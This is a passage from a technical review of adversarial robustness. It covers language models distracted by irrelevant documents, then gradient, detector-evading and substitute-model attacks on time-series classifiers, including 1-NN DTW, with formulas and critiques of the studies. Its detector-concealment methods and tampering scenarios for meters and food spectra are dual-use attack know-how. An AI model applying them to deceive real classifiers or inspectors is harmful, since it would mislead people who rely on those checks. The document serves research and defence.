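| MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |

On the two document tests, random text had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but the hard distractors cut them by more than half. This resembles the AddSent results, where a sentence did the most damage if it looked like an answer to the question. On the maths problems, the hard distractors lowered the score no more than random documents did.

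R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 2025 models that stronger ones have since replaced, but the weakness also appears in a system from late 2026. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that answered factual questions from memory, with and without added documents that didn't contain the answer. Adding the documents lowered its scores by 30% to 40% in relative terms. Training on questions with irrelevant documents cut the drop to 10%. As with AddSent, a test with a different kind of distractor would show how far that improvement extends.

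*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) compares irrelevant sentences chosen to do the most damage on each question with irrelevant sentences chosen at random, and finds that stronger selection does more damage. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that average accuracy hides changes in individual answers. If irrelevant text turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although one answer in ten has changed.

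### Better reading or familiar passages?

A model may score well on an old test because it reads better or because its training data included the test. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and the AddSent examples have been public since 2017, so large web training sets probably include many of them. A model that has memorized that Tesla moved to Prague can ignore a sentence about Chicago without working out whom the sentence describes.

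*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, January 2026) shows how hard the two explanations can be to separate. The study tested ELECTRA-base, a fairly small language model. After training on SQuAD, the model gave exactly the reference answer to 85.5% of ordinary questions and 68.9% of AddSent questions. After further training on a mixture of SQuAD and AddSent examples, it reached 90.0% and 88.4%, which seems to fix the weakness almost completely.

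However, AddSent's passages come from the SQuAD development set, and the paper doesn't describe keeping training and test examples separate. The training mixture contained 10,570 ordinary questions, exactly the number in the development set. If they were the same questions, the model had already seen the answers. The study also didn't test the model on a variant such as AddSentMod, so even with separate data the model could have learned the old shortcuts.

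The 68.9% from before that extra training is more believable. It suggests that newer models are less vulnerable even without special training, since BiDAF lost more than half its score on AddSent and ELECTRA-base lost about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the two studies scored answers differently, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh may have averaged over all the released examples instead of taking the worst sentence for each question.

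Familiarity with the test questions should make a model harder to distract, so it can't explain large drops like those on NoisyBench. It doesn't protect a model completely, since the AliceAI model lost a third of its score on questions it had to answer from memory. Small drops are harder to interpret because familiarity may have reduced them. Rajeev and colleagues, for instance, took their problems from a public collection that R1 may have trained on.

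The best evidence that reading has improved comes from tests where remembering the passage doesn't help. The questions in *Beat the AI* were new, and Bartolo and colleagues used separate passages for training and testing, so RoBERTa's gains there can't come from remembered answers. In the test by Welbl and colleagues, memorising answers would make a model do worse, because a model that has memorised "San Mateo" will tend to repeat it when the question changes. RoBERTa failed that test on 34.5% of questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT.

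## Do attacks made for images work on time series, and can people see them?

FGSM and BIM run on time series unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) tested both on a ResNet, a convolutional network, with 85 datasets from the UCR archive, the standard public collection of labelled time series. The attacks could change each value by up to ε = 0.1. FGSM reduced the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average, and BIM, which takes many small steps instead of one, reduced it by 56.89%.

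These reductions appear to be in percentage points rather than relative, though the paper doesn't specify. The Beef dataset has 30 test series, and the reported reductions of 56.7% and 66.7% are 17/30 and 20/30, rounded. Relative reductions would match both figures only if the network had initially classified all 30 correctly, which is unlikely on this dataset.

The figures probably understate how often the attacks worked. The attacks pushed each series away from the network's own prediction rather than the true label, so they sometimes corrected a mistake. On Ham, a two-class dataset of measurements from Spanish and French hams, BIM lowered accuracy from 80% to 21%, close to the 20% that would result from reversing every prediction.

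As with images, small changes are therefore enough to fool an undefended time-series network, and attacks that take many small steps work better than those that take a single large one. Some datasets were exceptions, though. Three of the six that were hardest to attack contain computer-generated series, and very short series were also harder to attack.

The best-known example uses a spectrum of coffee beans as the series, with wavelength in place of time. A small perturbation made the network classify Robusta beans as Arabica, which sell for more. Across the coffee dataset, FGSM lowered accuracy from 100% to 50%.

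### Why small changes show

Relative to the spread of the data, the budget of 0.1 was similar to the one usually used for images. Most series in the archive have a standard deviation of 1, so the budget was a tenth of a standard deviation. The usual image budget of 8/255 is about an eighth of the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixel values.

People notice small changes more easily in a plotted time series than in a photograph, where texture hides slight changes to thousands of pixels. A plotted series is a single line, and neighbouring measurements tend to have similar values, so a point that leaves the line is easy to see. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by changing one value by 37.72% in a photograph and in a heartbeat recording. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the recording has an obvious spike.

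FGSM moves every point by the full ε, so if ε is 0.1, a flat stretch at zero might become 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, with jumps of 0.2. BIM often produces a similar pattern because it clips the perturbation at ε and −ε. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) call this pattern a sawtooth and consider it easy to spot on a smooth series.

They measure the roughness of a series by how sharply it bends at each point:

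s(x) = 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)²

Here T is the number of points. If a perturbation alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, its second difference has a magnitude of 0.4 at every point, so its roughness is about 0.16. A gentle wave of the same height that repeats every 50 points has a roughness of about 0.000001. Both have an L-infinity size of 0.1, so they count equally against the usual budget.

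### Smooth or jagged?

Pialla and colleagues added a penalty for jagged changes. Their smooth gradient method searches for the perturbation r that minimises

−μ · KL(f(x), f(x + r)) + α · ‖r‖₂ + λ · Σᵢ |rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|

The first term rewards a large difference between the network's class probabilities before and after the change, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). The second term keeps the perturbation small, and the third adds up the jumps between neighbouring points. Over 100 points, the alternating perturbation's jumps total 19.8. The jumps in a single hump that rises to 0.1 and returns to zero total 0.2, however wide it is.

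The attacks targeted InceptionTime, a convolutional network, on the 128 datasets in a later version of the archive. The smooth attack succeeded about as often as BIM overall and had a smaller L2 norm on most datasets. Removing the smoothness term made the attack succeed more often on almost every dataset, apparently because jagged changes help to fool the network.

The team compared the attacks by eye on one beef spectrum and judged that only the smooth perturbation was unnoticeable, although it had the largest L2 norm. They also trained a small network to tell original series from altered ones. It was right 62.0% of the time for BIM and 54.5% for the smooth attack, where guessing would give 50%. The lower accuracy on the smooth attack supports their argument, but this is a weak test of stealth because the network barely detected even BIM's sawtooth pattern.

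Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that people notice slow changes, such as a stretch of the curve that has moved up, more than fast jitter. Their attack, SFAttack, concentrates on a shapelet, the stretch of a series that best separates one class from the others. If gₛ is the gradient on the shapelet and gᵣ the gradient on the rest, each step starts from

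p = gₛ/‖gₛ‖₂ + 0.1 · gᵣ/‖gᵣ‖₂

The attack then uses the discrete cosine transform to write p as a sum of waves, removes the slowest quarter of them and scales up the rest. Each remaining wave repeats at least once every eight points.

Gu and colleagues tested SFAttack on heartbeats, hand gestures and speech sounds, with three classifiers. It succeeded 83.7% of the time on average, and they report perturbations about 17.4% smaller in L2 than those of comparable attacks. On heartbeats, one convolutional network gave these results:

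| Attack | Success rate | L2 size | Size of the slow part |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.2% | 15.82 | 4.86 |
| PGD | 84.6% | 13.28 | 4.10 |
| Smooth gradient method | 80.4% | 14.25 | 5.02 |
| SFAttack | 83.5% | 10.34 | 2.27 |

SFAttack deletes slow waves, so its low figure in the last column is almost automatic. The L2 sizes are far above the stated budget of 0.25, so they are useful only for comparing the attacks with each other. Perturbing the shapelet instead of a random stretch helped somewhat, reducing the L2 size against InceptionTime from 15.28 to 13.25. But the shapelets apparently covered half of each series, so the perturbations weren't very local.

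Neither team asked people which changes they noticed, but the answer probably depends on the signal. Jitter stands out on a food spectrum, which is naturally smooth, but may pass for ordinary noise in a recording from electrodes on the skin. A slow bend could stand out in that recording if its baseline is normally steady. The penalty used by Pialla and colleagues doesn't fully enforce smoothness, because it is the same for a sudden step as for a gradual slope of equal height.

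### Hiding from a detector

An attacker can avoid deciding what looks natural by training a detector and then attacking it along with the classifier. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, first train a detector D on original series and strongly altered ones. They then weaken the attack by 20% at a time and retrain the detector, until its accuracy drops to 90% or below. After that, the detector stays fixed, and each step of the attack follows the gradient of

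L(f(x), y) − α · log D(x)

where D(x) is the detector's probability that someone has altered the series. The second term is nearly zero when the detector is 99% sure of an alteration and about 1.6α when its estimate falls to 20%. Raising the total therefore means fooling both networks. In another version, the attack uses the harmonic mean of the two losses, which is high only if both are high.

The team scored the attacks with F1, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. Efficiency is 1 minus the target classifier's F1 on altered series, and concealability is 1 minus the detector's F1. The table shows averages over six datasets and four kinds of network.

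| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| Smooth gradient method | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| With detector, sum of losses | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |
| With detector, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

These scores are probably optimistic. The team appears to have tested the attack on the same detector used to choose its perturbations, so the results don't show how well it would evade a detector it had never seen. The team also reports the best result among many settings. Their iterated FGSM had no limit on the total change, so over dozens of steps it could move a value much further than a standard attack would, making it easier to detect.

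The method worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random changes to single points. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that such changes leave no regular pattern for the detector to learn.

Wang and colleagues used four general anomaly detectors, which look for unusual series without training on examples of attacks. The detectors' F1 scores were 0.25 to 0.38 for PGD, 0.05 to 0.14 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.05 to 0.12 for TSFool, their own attack for time series. The Carlini-Wagner attack was designed for images, yet it was nearly as hard to detect as TSFool. Part of the visibility problem therefore comes from using a fixed budget of change at every point. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change is much less visible, although Pialla and colleagues still found a faint sawtooth in its output.

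### Does the altered series still fit its class?

Wang and colleagues object that even a very small perturbation can move a series away from the rest of its class. They measure this with a "camouflage coefficient":

C = (distance to the original class ÷ spread of that class) / (distance to the wrong class ÷ spread of that class)

Each distance is measured from the altered series to the average series of a class, and a class's spread is the average distance of its members from that average series. If an altered series is 3 from the average of its original class and 5 from that of the wrong one, and both classes have a spread of 4, C is (3/4)/(5/4) = 0.6. When C is above 1, the altered series is closer, relative to the spreads, to the class that the network wrongly chose, so the "error" is no longer surprising.

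TSFool looks for series that the network already misclassifies although they lie well inside their own class. To find them, it builds a simpler model that imitates the network but groups inputs by their raw values, and picks out series that only the simpler model classifies correctly. It then takes the nearest correctly classified series of the same class and moves it towards the misclassified one, stopping just before the network's prediction changes. Adding a little random noise then changes the prediction. The result is nearly a blend of two real series from one class, which helps explain why it looks natural.

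The targets were LSTMs, networks that process a series one step at a time, on ten datasets. TSFool's average success rate was 87.8% with a coefficient of 0.81, compared with 76.8% and 0.99 for PGD. The comparison of success rates is partly misleading, because TSFool starts only from correctly classified series and so can reach 100%. On a two-class dataset, an attack that started from every series and reversed every prediction would also correct the network's mistakes, so its success rate would equal the network's original accuracy. At least one other attack has exactly that rate on each of the six two-class datasets, such as 74% for heartbeats. When Wang and colleagues ran the other attacks on the same starting series as TSFool, the best one succeeded 84.3% of the time.

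TSFool also can't target every series an attacker might choose, since it needs a suitable misclassified one nearby. An extended version can target any series, with a success rate of 83.9%, but its perturbations are more than twice as large as the original version's, relative to the range of the data.

Wang and colleagues also ran the only human tests among these studies, with 65 volunteers and seven altered heartbeat recordings. In one test, volunteers saw each TSFool recording drawn over its original class and over the class the network had chosen, and picked the better fit. The original class got 57% of the votes and the network's class 36%, with the rest neutral. For two of the seven recordings, most volunteers picked the network's class. In the other test, volunteers compared TSFool with PGD, and 87% of the votes went to TSFool's version as the better fit to the original class.

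PGD was easy to beat because its default budget was 0.3 and its distortions were obvious. The tests also measured how well a recording fitted a class, not whether people could tell that someone had tampered with it. The split vote in the first test raises the possibility that some altered recordings no longer clearly belong to their original class.

For many series, an untrained person couldn't tell whether an attack had changed the true class. Few people can tell two coffee spectra apart, for example. Pialla and colleagues therefore used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of people. It compared series using dynamic time warping, a distance measure that first aligns them in time. On most of the roughly 20 datasets they checked, the classifier usually gave a series the same class before and after the attack, but on three it put all the altered series into a single class. They took this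 as a sign that the true class had changed, but the attack may have fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier too.

### Changing the timing instead of the values

A system for online handwriting recognition receives the path of the pen as a series of coordinates. Ordinary perturbations make the strokes tremble. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, leave most points where they are and change when the pen reaches them. Each round of their attack does two things:

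- it inserts a point halfway between two neighbours, where the path matters least to the network's answer;
- it deletes the point that matters most, apart from the first and last.

An attack on a pen stroke recorded as a series of points can insert one point and delete another. The number of points stays the same, but those between the two edits move one place earlier or later in the series. For example, if a pen passes through (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) and (4,0), inserting (0.5,0) and deleting (3,0) leaves the same line on the page but changes the coordinates at three of the five positions. The change is large when measured by an Lp norm. The attack is more like inserting and deleting characters in a text than adding noise to a photograph.

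On handwritten digits, the attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 98.9% to 25.5%. BIM lowered it further, to 10.9%, but the digits edited by the first attack were much better at fooling other kinds of network. Some characters changed class after one insertion and one deletion.

Tamura and colleagues measured visibility by drawing the characters and computing their structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. For lower-case letters, the score was 0.81 for the timing attack and 0.63 for BIM. The timing attack avoided most of the trembling seen with BIM, but it still changed the shapes. Deleting a point on a curve straightens that part of the stroke, and the edits tended to cluster in the important parts of a character. Enough deletions could flatten the loop of a 6 or a 9, which were among the easiest digits to attack. Nobody has tested whether people would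 still read these characters correctly.

### Who could alter a real signal?

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues list several people who might want to fool a time-series classifier. A trader could pass off cheap beans or adulterated beef as better products, and a carmaker could hide an engine fault. A household could conceal which appliances it uses or steal electricity, and someone could alter medical records to claim reimbursement for treatment. In their experiments, BIM lowered accuracy by 57% on a dataset of kettle, microwave and toaster use, and by 70.2% on engine noise.

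Faster attacks would make such tampering easier to do in bulk. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, train a separate network, the generator G, to produce the perturbation in one pass. They keep the classifier fixed and adjust the generator to minimise

L(f(x + ε · tanh(G(x))), opposite label)

The tanh function keeps each change between −ε and ε. Once trained, the generator does not need the classifier's gradients. On strawberry spectra, it changed 97.3% of one convolutional network's predictions, about the same as iterated FGSM (96.9%). On household power use, it changed 45.6%, compared with 88.7% for iterated FGSM. The generator percentages are the best results from several generators.

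GENADA makes attacks faster but not harder to see. Its budget, ε, was 0.3 to 0.4, three to four times that of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. The finished attack keeps only the sign of the generator's output, so every value again moves by the full ε. Baronov and colleagues report visible artefacts, in some cases worse than those of iterated FGSM.

All of these experiments changed numbers in a file after the measurement. The correct label stays the same however the altered curve looks, because the beans are still Robusta. But an attacker who can rewrite the whole file could more simply copy in a genuine Arabica spectrum, which needs no gradients and leaves no sawtooth. A small perturbation is useful only if something prevents a full replacement, for example if an inspector compares the file with an earlier copy, or if a tampered sensor can shift its readings only slightly.

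An attacker who works through the sensor or the physical source has less freedom. None of these studies tested such an attack, but some of the limits follow from how the signals arise:

- **Electricity.** A household meter normally can't show negative consumption, and its readings have to add up to a plausible bill. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues note that meters typically record once an hour, which gives 24 values a day, whereas their appliance data has 720.
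- **Food.** Mixing another substance into coffee changes whole bands of neighbouring wavelengths together, so it can't produce a sawtooth.
- **Filtering.** Many devices average their readings. An average over eight readings completely cancels a wave that repeats every eight, and it weakens faster ones, so it would remove much of what SFAttack adds. A smooth perturbation would mostly survive.
- **Timing.** Every attack described here calculates its changes from the complete series. A device that alters readings as they arrive can't go back and change the earlier ones.

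Ismail Fawaz and colleagues cite the diesel emissions scandal as a real attack of this kind, but the software in those cars made the engines run more cleanly during laboratory tests, so the sensors measured real emissions. The case shows that companies have a motive to mislead an automatic test, but it didn't involve small changes to a time series.

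## How are classifiers that align series in time attacked?

All the time-series attacks described so far targeted neural networks. An older family of classifiers aligns a new series in time with stored examples, then compares them directly. Pialla and colleagues relied on one of these classifiers to judge whether an attack had changed a series' true class. Attackers can fool these classifiers too, even without a loss function to guide the attack.

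### Aligning before comparing

An elastic similarity measure matches the points of two series before comparing them, so that shifts and stretches in time add little to the measured difference. *Advances on Time Series Analysis using Elastic Measures of Similarity* (Oregi, 2020) sets out the rules for an alignment path, which is the list of matched pairs. The path must start by matching the first points of the two series and end by matching their last points. Each step moves forward by one point in one series or in both, so the path never skips a point or goes back, but one point can match several points of the other series. Each matched pair has a penalty, and the measure is the lowest total penalty of any allowed path.

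In dynamic time warping (DTW), the best-known elastic measure, the cost of a pair is the squared difference between its two values. Two series of 60 points have about 10⁴⁴ allowed paths, but a program can find the cheapest by filling in a table of 3,600 cells:

D(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + min{D(i−1, j), D(i−1, j−1), D(i, j−1)}

Here D(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i points of x with the first j points of y. D(0, 0) is 0, and all other cells outside the table are infinite. The value in the last cell is DTW(x, y), though some researchers, including Oregi, take its square root.

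The table below compares x = (0, 0, 1, 0) with y = (0, 1, 0, 0), which have the same spike one step apart. Bold cells mark the best path.

| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 1 | y₃ = 0 | y₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |

In the cell for x₃ and y₂, for example, the two values are equal, so the pair adds 0 to the total. The lowest value in a neighbouring cell, the one diagonally above, is also 0. The path matches both leading zeros of x with the first zero of y, then the two spikes, then the final zero of x with both remaining zeros of y. The DTW distance is 0, while the squared Euclidean distance is 2.

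Users often limit how far a path may stray from matching points at the same position. A Sakoe-Chiba band allows a pair (i, j) only if i and j differ by at most a chosen number. A limit of 0 allows only point-by-point matching, so the distance in the example is 2 again. With a limit of 1, the distance is 0. Oregi cites tests on seven datasets in which narrow bands generally made DTW classifiers more accurate.

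Other elastic measures adapt edit distance, which counts changes to a text, to real numbers. They treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold. Above the threshold, the edit distance for real sequences (EDR) adds 1 to the total however large the difference is, while the edit distance with real penalty (ERP), as Oregi presents it, adds the difference itself. With a threshold of 0.5, matching 0 with 5 adds 1 under EDR, 5 under ERP and 25 under DTW. A single extreme value therefore affects DTW far more than EDR.

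### A classifier without a gradient

The simplest way to classify with an elastic measure is to find the nearest neighbour: compute the distance from the new series to every labelled training series and return the label of the closest. When the distance is DTW, this classifier is usually called 1-NN DTW.

Suppose the training set contains (0, 1, 0, 0), labelled "spike", and (0, 0, 0, 0), labelled "flat". The new series (0, 0, 1, 0) has a squared Euclidean distance of 2 from the first and 1 from the second, so 1-NN with Euclidean distance labels it "flat". The DTW distances are 0 and 1, so 1-NN with DTW labels it "spike".

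*Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) describes 1-NN DTW as a classic benchmark for time-series classification, though one that is highly sensitive to noise in the training set.

The methods developed for images need a loss whose gradient shows how to change the input. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no training phase and so no training loss. It outputs only a label, which stays the same under almost any tiny change to the input and switches only when a training series from another class becomes the closest. The gradient of this output is zero nearly everywhere, so FGSM could not use it to choose a perturbation.

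### Replacing the nearest neighbour with a weighted vote

Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Crafting for Time Series Classification with Elastic Similarity Measures*, solved this by attacking a smooth approximation of the classifier. Oregi's thesis gives the full account. Instead of one winner, every training series uₖ gets a weight that shrinks as its distance from the input u grows:

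wₖ = exp(−DTW(u, uₖ)) / Σᵣ exp(−DTW(u, uᵣ))

The probability of a class is the sum of the weights of its training series. The exponent in the thesis is minus the squared distance, which is equivalent because that distance is the square root of the DTW used here.

The thesis also divides each class probability by K, the number of training series. This must be a mistake, because the probabilities would then add up to 1/K instead of 1. The experiment used 60 training series and six classes, and the attack aims to push the probability of the correct class below 1/6. With the extra factor, no probability could exceed 1/60, so every unaltered series would already meet that condition. The factor doesn't affect the direction of the gradient.

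The weighted vote can give a different label from the nearest neighbour. If class A has one training series at a distance of 1 and class B has three at 1.5, the nearest neighbour belongs to A, but the vote assigns B a probability of about 65%. An attack that works on the smooth version may therefore fail against the real classifier.

To get a gradient, the attacker has to differentiate DTW, which includes a search for the best path. A very small change to the input almost never changes which path is best. The attacker can therefore hold the path fixed and differentiate only the costs along it:

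∂DTW(x, y)/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ 2(xᵢ − yⱼ), summed over the points yⱼ matched with xᵢ

For x = (0, 0, 2, 0) and y = (0, 1, 0, 0), the best path is the same as in the table above. It matches the 2 with the 1, so DTW is 1. The derivative for the third point is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, and the other three derivatives are zero because each zero in x matches only zeros in y. Lowering the third point to 1.9 reduces DTW by 0.19, from 1 to 0.81, which is close to the predicted drop of 0.2. The squared Euclidean distance has the gradient (0, −2, 4, 0). Moving x against this gradient would create a second spike where y has one, whereas reducing DTW only requires lowering the existing spike.

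This method doesn't work for every elastic measure. EDR assigns a penalty of either 0 or 1 to a pair, so its derivative along a path is zero almost everywhere. An attacker would need a smoother penalty or a search that doesn't use gradients.

The gradient of a class probability combines the gradients of all the distances. If gₖ is the gradient of DTW(u, uₖ) and ḡ is the weighted average of all of them, then

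∇P(class) = Σₖ wₖ · (ḡ − gₖ), summed over the training series of that class

The input (0, 0, 2, 0) is at a distance of 1 from the earlier "spike" training series and 4 from the "flat" one, so the classifier gives "spike" a probability of 95%. The gradient of this probability is positive at the third point and zero elsewhere, so the attack lowers that point. At 0.5 the two distances are equal, and at 0.4 the classifier labels the series "flat". A person might well label it "flat" too, in which case the altered series isn't an adversarial example.

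### Three attacks and one test

Two of the attacks follow the gradient. The first takes a single step:

u′ = u − ε · ∇P/‖∇P‖₂

Here P is the probability of the correct class. Dividing by the length of the gradient makes the step exactly ε long. The gradient can be tiny. For example, if the nearest series of the correct class is at a distance of 10 and the nearest of any other class is at 40, the other class has a weight of roughly 10⁻¹³. The gradient's direction is still useful, but without rescaling, the input would hardly move.

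The second attack divides the same total length into 25 steps. It recalculates the alignments and the gradient after each step, much as BIM does for images.

The third is a genetic search, which needs class probabilities but no gradient. It is designed to minimise both the DTW distance from the original series and the probability of the correct class. These goals conflict, so the search keeps a set of candidates, none of which is worse than another on both counts. It used a population of 100 perturbations and up to 10,000 evaluations. From the final set, Oregi took the perturbation that brought the correct class's probability closest to 1/6 while staying below it. This threshold guarantees that another class is more probable, but it is stricter than necessary, since a class with 45% is also less probable than one with 55%.

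Oregi tested the attacks on Synthetic Control, a dataset of 60-point series in six classes, on which 1-NN DTW has an accuracy of 0.993. Oregi split the dataset's 300 test series into five equal groups, trained a separate classifier on each of four groups, partly to test whether attacks transfer between classifiers, and attacked series from the fifth. The four classifiers averaged 0.979 accuracy on the fifth group. The table shows how often each attack fooled the classifier it was made for.

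| Attack | Success rates across four classifiers | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 86–95% | 211 of 235 |
| 25 gradient steps | 98–100% | 233 of 235 |
| Genetic search | 100% | 235 of 235 |

The counts are reconstructed from the percentages, which match fractions of 58 or 59 series, so Oregi seems to have attacked only the series that each classifier had classified correctly before the attack. As with images, many small steps worked better than one large step. The results also suggest that the weighted vote was a good enough substitute for the nearest neighbour on this dataset.

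The genetic search succeeded most often but needed far more computation. Each evaluation compares a candidate with the 60 training series and the original. Each comparison fills 3,600 cells, and a full search fills about 2.2 billion cells for one altered series, roughly 400 times as many as the 25-step attack.

The gradient attacks could change a series by an L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) of at most ε = 4.0. Spread evenly over 60 points, this is 0.52 per point, or about half a standard deviation if the series has a standard deviation of 1, like most in the archive. The attacks of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues could change each value by at most 0.1, which limits the L2 distance to 0.77 for a series of this length.

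Oregi describes the difference between original and altered series as almost negligible in most cases. That is hard to reconcile with such a large perturbation budget, though jagged series could hide some of the change. Nobody asked people whether the altered series still belonged to their original classes. Without that check, and with only one dataset, the experiment shows that attackers can use gradients to steer 1-NN DTW's predictions, but not how small a change is enough.

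### Attacking a copy of the classifier

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, avoided differentiating DTW altogether. They trained a neural network to imitate 1-NN DTW and attacked the network. This is the substitute-model approach known from black-box attacks on images, and it has three stages:

1. The attacker runs the 1-NN DTW classifier once on each of a set of series that it wasn't trained on, and records its answers.
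2. A small convolutional network, the student, learns to give the same answers. This kind of imitation is called distillation.
3. A second network, the generator, learns to alter series so that the student moves towards a chosen wrong class. The attacker then tries the altered series on the original classifier.

The generator receives a series x and the student's gradient for it, and returns an altered series x̂. Training minimises

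β · (squared difference between x̂ and x) + (squared difference between s(x̂) and r)

where s(x̂) is the student's list of class probabilities and r is the list the attacker wants. To construct r, the attack sets the target class to 1.5 times the highest original probability and rescales the list so that it adds up to 1. If the student gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is the target, r is about 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The constant β controls how strongly the generator avoids large changes. Once trained, it produces each altered series in one pass.

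Karim and colleagues tested two versions. In the black-box version, the student learns only from predicted labels. In the version they call white-box, it also learns from probabilities calculated from the DTW distances. Their formula uses only the closest training series of each class, so the most probable class is always the one that 1-NN DTW would choose, which avoids the mismatch in Oregi's weighted vote. In the earlier example, with one class A series at distance 1 and three class B series at distance 1.5, the formula gives A a probability of 62%.

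They attacked classifiers for 42 datasets, mainly sensor readings and medical signals, and reported the number of successful attacks instead of a success rate. The black-box attack on 1-NN DTW had between 1,843 successes, on Wafer, and none, on Trace. They nevertheless state that all 42 datasets were susceptible. On Trace, changing the target class produced nine successes with the black-box attack and three with the other attack.

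The changes weren't small here either. The version that used probabilities had a median mean squared change of about 0.13 across the datasets, which corresponds to a change of roughly 0.37 per point. The mean squared change for FGSM with a budget of 0.1 is 0.01.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020) applied the same method to series with several channels, such as the three axes of a motion sensor. Their classifier adds up the DTW distances of the separate channels. The table gives the total number of successes over 18 datasets, whose test sets contain about 10,700 series.

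| Attack | 1-NN DTW | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, through a student | 1,015 | 245 |
| White-box | 858 | 3,018 |

The black-box attack on 1-NN DTW succeeded somewhere between 9% and 19% of the time. The rate is uncertain because Harford and colleagues describe evaluating the attack on half of each test set, but some of their counts for the convolutional network exceed half the set. *ReLATE* (2025), a study of how to choose robust classifiers, cites their work as showing that 1-NN DTW is highly vulnerable, which seems too strong for a rate this low.

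### Is 1-NN DTW harder to fool than a neural network?

Both teams conclude that 1-NN DTW is more robust than the convolutional network. They base this on the white-box results, where the attacker used the convolutional network's own gradients but only a student model's gradients for 1-NN DTW. In that comparison, Karim and colleagues had more successes against the convolutional network on 36 of the 42 datasets.

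The black-box comparison is fairer because the attacker had to work through a student model in both cases, and it reverses the result. Karim and colleagues fooled 1-NN DTW more often than the convolutional network on 32 of the 42 datasets, and Harford and colleagues did so on 14 of the 18. Both groups write at one point that the black-box attack succeeded more often against the convolutional network, but their detailed results show the opposite.

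This doesn't prove that 1-NN DTW is the weaker classifier. Karim and colleagues' black-box attack changed the series significantly more when the target was 1-NN DTW, and larger changes fool classifiers more easily. The student model may also have imitated one classifier better than the other. Neither team ran a proper comparison, which would allow equally large changes against both targets and attack each with its own gradients. Oregi's method makes such a gradient attack possible for DTW.

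A low success rate for attacks made through a student model may also reflect the student's poor imitation of the target more than the target's robustness. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried a student model in a pilot experiment on a gesture dataset and succeeded only 2.3% of the time. They attribute this to the variety of time-series classifiers, which makes it hard for one model to imitate another. Their own attack needs no student model. It searches for the few most influential points in a series and estimates the slope at each by changing that point alone. In principle it could work on 1-NN DTW if the classifier revealed its distances, but they tested only neural networks.

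Later work also concentrates on neural networks. For example, *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) uses DTW to measure an attacker's changes to a series, but the classifier under attack is a neural network.

### The unused freedom to warp

None of the gradient attacks on 1-NN DTW deliberately uses shifts in time. Oregi's two gradient attacks keep the L2 size of the perturbation within ε. This also keeps the square root of DTW within ε, because DTW takes the minimum over all allowed alignments, and matching the series point by point is one of them. But the limit excludes many series that are close by DTW and far away by L2. The generator of Karim and colleagues has a similar restriction, since it is penalized for every change position by position. Only the genetic search measures changes by DTW and so could warp a series without penalty, though Oregi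 doesn't report whether it did.

Warping might seem useless against a classifier designed to ignore it. However, DTW charges for every matched pair, so repeating a value that fits badly makes the total cost higher. Take the series x = (0, 0, 0, 1) and a stretched version, x′ = (0, 1, 1, 1). The DTW distance between them is 0. Suppose the training set has one series from each of two classes:

| | Class A: (0, 0, 0, 2) | Class B: (1, 1, 1, 1) |
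|---|---|---|
| x = (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| x′ = (0, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The classifier assigns x to class A and x′ to class B, although the two series are identical under DTW, the measure it uses to compare them. Under the measure used in the gradient attacks, the change is √2, or about 1.41, so an attacker with a budget of 1 could never reach x′. An attacker limited only by DTW could reach it with a budget of zero.

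A Sakoe-Chiba band with a limit of 1 would raise the measured size of the change from 0 to 1, but it wouldn't protect the classifier, because all four distances in the table would stay the same. Whether x′ is a valid adversarial example depends on what the series records. The original label is still correct after the stretch if it indicates only that a machine was switched on, but the stretch changes the correct label if the label indicates how long the machine ran.

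## Should changes to a time series be measured by alignment distance?

Taha Belkhouja, Yan Yan and Janardhan Rao Doppa see the freedom to stretch a series in time as an advantage. In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022), they argue for DTW budgets, saying that a change within a Euclidean budget can turn a series into a member of another class.

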